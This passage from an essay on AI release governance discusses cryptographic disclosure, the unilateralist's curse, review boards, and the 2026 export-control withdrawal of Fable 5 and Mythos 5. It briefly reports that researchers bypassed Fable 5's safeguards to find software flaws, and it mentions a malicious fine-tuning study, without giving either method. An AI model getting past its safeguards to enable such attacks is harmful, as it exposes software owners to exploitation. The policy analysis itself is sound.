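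The duty to warn and the duty not to arm attackers are easier to reconcile here than in the case of the flaw-finding model, because a general warning already tells people what to do. Fairness is harder to achieve, because Cloudflare got a briefing, while a small firm or a foreign hospital that relies on the same algorithms apparently got only the public warning. On honesty, the companies state plainly what they are withholding, but without the dates, outsiders can't check their claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly".

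Anthropic had published other cryptographic findings that year. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a new digital signature scheme and on a weakened form of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. In November the company showed outside cryptographers and the US government its draft papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. It then published the most important papers in full, so that others could test the work and find its limits. It said these results had no practical consequences for today's security systems.

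Anthropic was therefore most secretive about the findings on cryptography in use, as proportionality would recommend. But the joint statement doesn't present this as a rule, and the US government's advice may also have influenced the decision.

The November papers also illustrate the harm that secrecy can do. Rumours of a devastating breakthrough spread before publication, and Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wished that commentators had waited for the disclosure. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes Elliot Glazer, who blamed the unnecessary panic on the people who had kept the results secret for weeks. The secret was also poorly kept. A man who said he had been shown one of the papers posted its title in scrambled form, and somebody had unscrambled it by the next morning.

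A less restrictive option for the December findings might have been to show the details to independent cryptographers under a promise of confidentiality, much as IBBIS does for the protein data. The joint statement doesn't mention any such arrangement. A group of more than 20 cryptographers that reviewed the November papers has asked laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each attempt. This information would help people choose sound systems, but a long enough list of those that resisted would reveal the weak ones by elimination.

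The companies also give no date or condition for publishing the rest. They could promise to publish once the most important systems have switched, or once somebody else publishes the same weaknesses. Without such a condition, a justified delay could become permanent secrecy that nobody has to defend.

### What the published reasons show

Only BigScience named ethical theories when explaining its approach, and it named the three standard ones to set them aside. Its release reflected its two aims, wide access and less misuse, by combining open weights with a restrictive licence. But its charter doesn't explain why that combination was better than any other.

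OpenAI's reasons for publishing gpt-oss mainly concern effects, such as who would gain access and how much the release would add to existing dangers. The clearest moral weighing is in a smaller decision, where Wallace and colleagues made a judgement of proportionality without calling it one. They considered whether describing their malicious training would help attackers. They described it only in general terms, kept the retrained weights private, and concluded that the remaining danger did not outweigh the benefits of transparency.

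Horvitz comes closest to the language of proportionality when he writes about balancing openness and security. OpenAI and Anthropic cite the need to give defenders time and "best practice in cryptography", where people come to trust systems that survive repeated attempts to break them. This practice supports looking for weaknesses, but it also depends on outsiders being able to examine the results.

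Considering facts about patches and rival models doesn't make the deciders consequentialists. A duty theorist needs the same facts to avoid arming attackers, and a virtue ethicist needs them to work out what a responsible researcher would do. Adherents of all three frameworks could have signed the joint statement on cryptography.

They might disagree about what should happen next. Suppose that by 2031 most important systems have switched but some clinics have not, and that mathematicians could learn a great deal from the withheld methods. A consequentialist would compare the value of that knowledge with the expected harm to the clinics' patients, and might publish. A duty theorist might insist on helping the clinics switch before publishing, however much the mathematicians would gain. A virtue ethicist would ask whether the companies had helped anyone switch in the meantime.

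## Who should decide

As things stand, if people disagree in 2031 about whether to publish the withheld cryptographic methods, OpenAI and Anthropic would decide, with advice from the US government.

Competence alone can't settle who should decide, because reasonable people weigh the considerations differently and there is no way for everybody to check which weighing is correct. In the earlier example with a 2% chance of an attack, a laboratory that valued outside researchers' knowledge for its own sake, at $200 million, would publish the model's weights without making any mistake of fact or arithmetic. A clinic that places no value on that knowledge still has to live with the risk, and can ask why the laboratory's figure should count instead of its own.

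Who should decide is a question of legitimacy, meaning whether someone has the right to decide for others, including those who think the decision is wrong. A legitimate decision can still be a bad one. The laboratory that develops a model knows it better than anyone, but that doesn't give the laboratory the right to decide how much danger a clinic should accept.

### The public's values

Selgelid argues that policy on dangerous research should reflect citizens' values, how much weight they give each one, and how willing they are to take risks. He finds that writers on gain-of-function research clearly agree on the need for wider consultation and more openness in decisions. Scientists who decide alone impose serious risks on people who never consented, and some of those scientists may have conflicts of interest.

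There is reason to ask citizens about a release decision even though most know little about software flaws, because the decision also depends on things that security experts know no better than anyone else. When the chance of an attack was 0.5%, publishing came out ahead if losses counted the same as gains, and vetted access came out ahead if losses counted triple. Experts can estimate the chance of an attack, but they have no special knowledge of how much extra a loss should count. Their own work also involves some value judgments, because they choose which harms to look for and how much evidence is enough.

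Consultation is also slow. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 in June, which is too short a gap to hold a citizens' assembly on each model. Citizens could instead help set the rules in advance, and Selgelid's argument applies to policy as well as to single decisions. The citizens would need to answer specific questions, such as how large a chance of an attack they would accept in return for wider access. The public deliberation behind the Montréal Declaration left such questions open.

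Some facts have to stay secret. A public debate about the details of a cryptographic weakness would reveal it to attackers. Voters could still debate how long a company may keep such a weakness secret, and let a small group with security clearance apply the resulting rule.

People abroad are the hardest to include in the decision. An attack that an American model made possible could close a hospital in Kenya, and the patients there have no vote in the United States. Selgelid wants governments to consult other countries, but a government answers mainly to its own citizens. Strict rules can also be unfair to foreigners. Selgelid mentions a concern that requiring the most secure laboratories for bird flu experiments would shut out scientists in poorer countries. Expensive conditions for access to AI models could shut them out too.

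### Five laboratories with the same model

Letting each laboratory decide alone also makes a harmful release more likely, even if every laboratory cares only about the common good. Suppose five laboratories have built equivalents of the flaw-finding model, and publishing any one of them would do more harm than good. If each laboratory independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that all five decide correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. There is therefore about a 41% chance that at least one publishes.

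If each of *N* laboratories independently has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to release a model, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Even if the laboratories' estimates are right on average, the most optimistic laboratory in effect decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse.

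The opposite error becomes more likely if every laboratory has a veto. Suppose that publishing would do more good than harm, and each of five laboratories independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. Then there is a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks the release.

Bostrom and colleagues give some historical examples. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. It may be too soon to tell whether they were wrong. A clearer mistake was Thomas Austin's decision to import a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, which any one of many people could have done alone.

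Their remedy is a "principle of conformity". People who can act alone, or block others alone, should become less likely to do so, by enough to remove the bias. They suggest three ways to do this:

- The laboratories can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts.
- Each laboratory can demand a larger expected benefit before publishing, because if it is the only one in favour, it has probably overestimated. In one version of their model, a laboratory that is one of two should publish only if its estimate of the net benefit exceeds zero by about half the typical error. If it is one of four, the margin should be the whole of the typical error.
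- Each laboratory can keep its own opinion but follow a law, a vote or some other group procedure. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, though nobody would accept it.

The table compares some of these procedures, assuming that each laboratory has a 10% chance of error in either direction.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful model gets published | Chance that a good model stays unpublished |
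|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory may publish | 41% | Almost 0% |
| Any laboratory may veto | Almost 0% | 41% |
| One laboratory, chosen in advance, decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Majority voting works well here only because the laboratories' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same faulty test, they will make the same mistakes and still vote to publish the harmful model 10% of the time. Real laboratories use many of the same tests and hire from the same universities, so the true figure is probably between 0.9% and 10%.

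A vote also requires deciding who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest polling everyone able to take the action, but note that this excludes people who could have built the technology and chose not to because they thought it was a bad idea. A poll of laboratories with flaw-finding models would therefore leave out the most cautious laboratories, as well as every hospital. A wider vote would be fairer, but more people would have to learn about the dangerous finding. A vote also would not stop a laboratory that intends to publish regardless of what the others think.

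Connor Leahy acted much as the principle recommends when he decided not to release his copy of GPT-2, but the students at Brown University published their own model anyway. Deferring to national law can fail in a similar way, because the country most in favor of a release is also the most likely to allow it.

One objection to the principle is that it would have stopped people like Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that outsiders might have voted for the leak. They also accept that the principle does harm where people are already too deferential.

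In AI, the objection is much stronger when it concerns warning about a model than when it concerns releasing the model's weights. An employee who tells a regulator that a model is dangerous doesn't give anyone the means to do harm, and the colleagues who would vote on whether to give the warning may have something to hide. A laboratory that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can't take them back, so it has more reason to seek agreement first.

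### Review boards and professional bodies

A developer can decide quickly and knows the most about its model, but it also has revenue at stake. The smallest change to letting the developer decide alone is to add an internal review board. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and other groups concerned with AI, says such a board could follow anything from a short checklist to a long process with several stages. It suggests a fast route for work that is clearly low-risk, so that researchers don't avoid the board. It also warns that researchers want to publish for their careers, while companies may want to keep advances secret or may find it safer to refuse.

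An internal board answers to the same managers as everyone else, so it can't do much to make the laboratory's values acceptable to outsiders. An independent board can do more. Suppose all five laboratories need the approval of the same board, which also makes mistakes 10% of the time. The chance that a harmful model gets published falls from 41% to 4%, because a laboratory and the board both have to be wrong, but the chance that a good model stays unpublished rises to 10%. These figures again assume independent errors, so the board would have to run its own tests instead of just reading the laboratory's.

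The US biosecurity advisory board reviewed the experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets. According to Selgelid, it first recommended publishing the findings without the detailed methods, then approved revised versions in full, and the papers appeared in 2012. Critics still thought the papers might help someone build a weapon. Whether or not the second decision was right, the board could change its mind because it had started with the cautious option, whereas full publication could not have been reversed.

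Professional bodies can set norms for a whole field. Partnership on AI has made six recommendations on publishing research, addressed to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It addresses all of them because an organisation that acts alone may be penalised. For example, a conference may reject a paper whose authors withhold their training data, or a competitor may launch a similar system while a careful laboratory is still developing safeguards. An ambitious young researcher may also choose an employer that lets everyone publish everything.

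It has also proposed a pool of experts to advise on difficult cases under confidentiality agreements. The pool might include security specialists, ethicists, representatives of affected communities and science fiction writers, who are good at imagining things going wrong. Including affected communities would partly meet Selgelid's demand, and the confidentiality agreements would help with secrecy.

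Such a pool is weak because it can only advise. It could award a stamp of approval, but a company could publish without one. Conferences have some power over academics who need to publish papers, but almost none over a company that can post weights on its own website. Somebody would also have to choose the experts, and outsiders might accuse them of gatekeeping.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

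A government can compel every developer in its territory to comply. The US government showed this in June 2026, just after announcing a voluntary approach. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asked developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before other trusted partners received them. A classified process would determine which models were powerful enough to be covered.

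Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and withdrew both three days later because of the Commerce Department's export controls. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

The government gave no public explanation at the time. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, so the marginal risk was small. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

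The government may have had other reasons for the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The report had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with the company. If the report was true, the order had a different aim and might have been easier to justify. But outsiders can't judge whether a restriction is suitable or necessary without knowing its purpose.

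The legal grounds didn't make the aim any clearer. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The official in charge of export controls later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

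A senior White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". If so, the government did try something less restrictive first. It also acted within days of learning about a possible danger, faster than a public consultation could have. A government that has to act this quickly can be justified in explaining its decision afterwards, but it still has to explain it.

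The controls ended through a private agreement. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It also reports that Mythos 5 would go only to approved US organisations. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic's customers had no say in that trade-off, and foreign hospitals had no say in who would get Mythos 5 first.

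### Licensing without a licence

On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. It launched the model more widely only after the administration approved the launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although the June executive order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI agreed to the limits, but it did so just after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

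The administration reportedly finalised its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for the legal site Lawfare. He listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

"Licensing" seems a fair description of the effect on the largest US developers, though only two cases support it. But the arrangement may give developers less protection than an ordinary licensing law, which sets out what applicants have to prove and where they can appeal. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers have limited ability to challenge a decision that their model is covered, since the record is classified and the order doesn't define a standard. The arrangement also lacks the main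 advantage of a licensing law, which is that everyone has to comply. The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

An appeal can make the government defend its reasons to a judge, as a separate dispute shows. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California found this was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the administration, not a response to a credible threat. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic, which asked for a rehearing, as Frazier (2026) explains in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*. Whichever court was right, the government had to justify the designation in court, which it never had to do for the export controls because it and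 Anthropic settled that matter privately.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases if the process is set out in law, transparent and fair. The Atlantic Council proposes that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model, even if some of the tests stay classified, along with a way to appeal. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

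The written finding would have made the most difference in June, while the time limit would have made none because the controls lasted only 18 days. But requiring *ongoing* harm is too strict for the worst dangers. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, the government should not have to wait until people are ill. Credible evidence of severe and imminent harm would be a better test, as long as the government still had to put it in writing.

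### Concentrated power

Secret control over releases would be dangerous even if every restriction so far had been justified. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries that the president could let one political party have a new model before an election and keep it from the other, or hold back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but if the criteria and the list of trusted partners are secret, outsiders could not tell whether they had happened.

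In *Locked Down*, Leicht compares advanced AI to tanks, missiles and other powerful technologies that states have taken control of. He thinks governments will inevitably do the same with AI and have real security reasons for it. He also fears that their power could become entrenched, because an agency that has the best tools for breaking into computers and also decides who else may have them is harder for courts, journalists or voters to challenge. He therefore wants security measures that distribute some of that power.

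Keeping the government out would leave much of this power with a few companies. Anthropic chose the 50 or so organisations that got access to Mythos Preview, and no voter could remove the people who made that choice. Open weights spread power most widely, which is the best argument for them, but some of that power goes to criminals.

The power to decide can also be divided. A legislature could set the criteria, an independent body could test the model, an agency could enforce the result and a court could hear appeals. The developer could still withhold the model for its own reasons, but it could not use safety as a pretext.

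Dividing power can block good releases, because each added approver can veto them. Suppose a developer, a review board and an agency must all approve a release, and each independently rejects 10% of good ones. Together they would block 27% of good releases. That may be acceptable for a model that could cause a catastrophe, since the developer can still release it later, but it is far too many for ordinary models, which should not need three approvals. Appeals can correct some mistaken refusals, but only if the people refused know the reasons.
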